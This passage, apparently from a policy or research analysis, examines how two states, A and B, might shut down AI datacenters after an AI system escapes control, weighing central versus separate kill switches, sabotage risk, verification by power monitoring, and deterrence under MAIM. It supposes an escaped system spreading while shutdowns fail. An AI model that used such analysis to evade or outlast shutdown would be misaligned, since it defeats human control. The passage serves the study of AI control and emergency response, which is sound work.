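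But a saboteur that gained control of a central switch could stop all ten sites with one command, just as B could. Separate switches would be safer against sabotage, though less reliable in an emergency. If each worked 99 percent of the time and failures were independent, all ten would work about 90 percent of the time. Staff could try again at a site where the switch had failed, but the system might use the extra time to spread.

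The pledge would make a host-controlled shutdown more useful, because B would have less reason to hide an escape than under MAIM. If B trusted A not to exploit the admission, it could ask for help and shut the system down sooner. B might still hesitate if it expected A to push ahead with its own AI program while B's cluster was offline.

A would also want some assurance that the shutdown worked. It could watch a site's power use during a planned test. This would reveal less than an inspection inside the building, but B would still have to give up some of the concealment that protects the site. A would also learn nothing about sites it had never found.

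If B's leaders refused to use their switches, hardening would leave A worse off in an emergency than if B's sites had been easy to disable. A would have to accept the risk from the escaped system or attack with much more force, at more sites. B's leaders would then find it even harder to believe that the attack was a safety measure.
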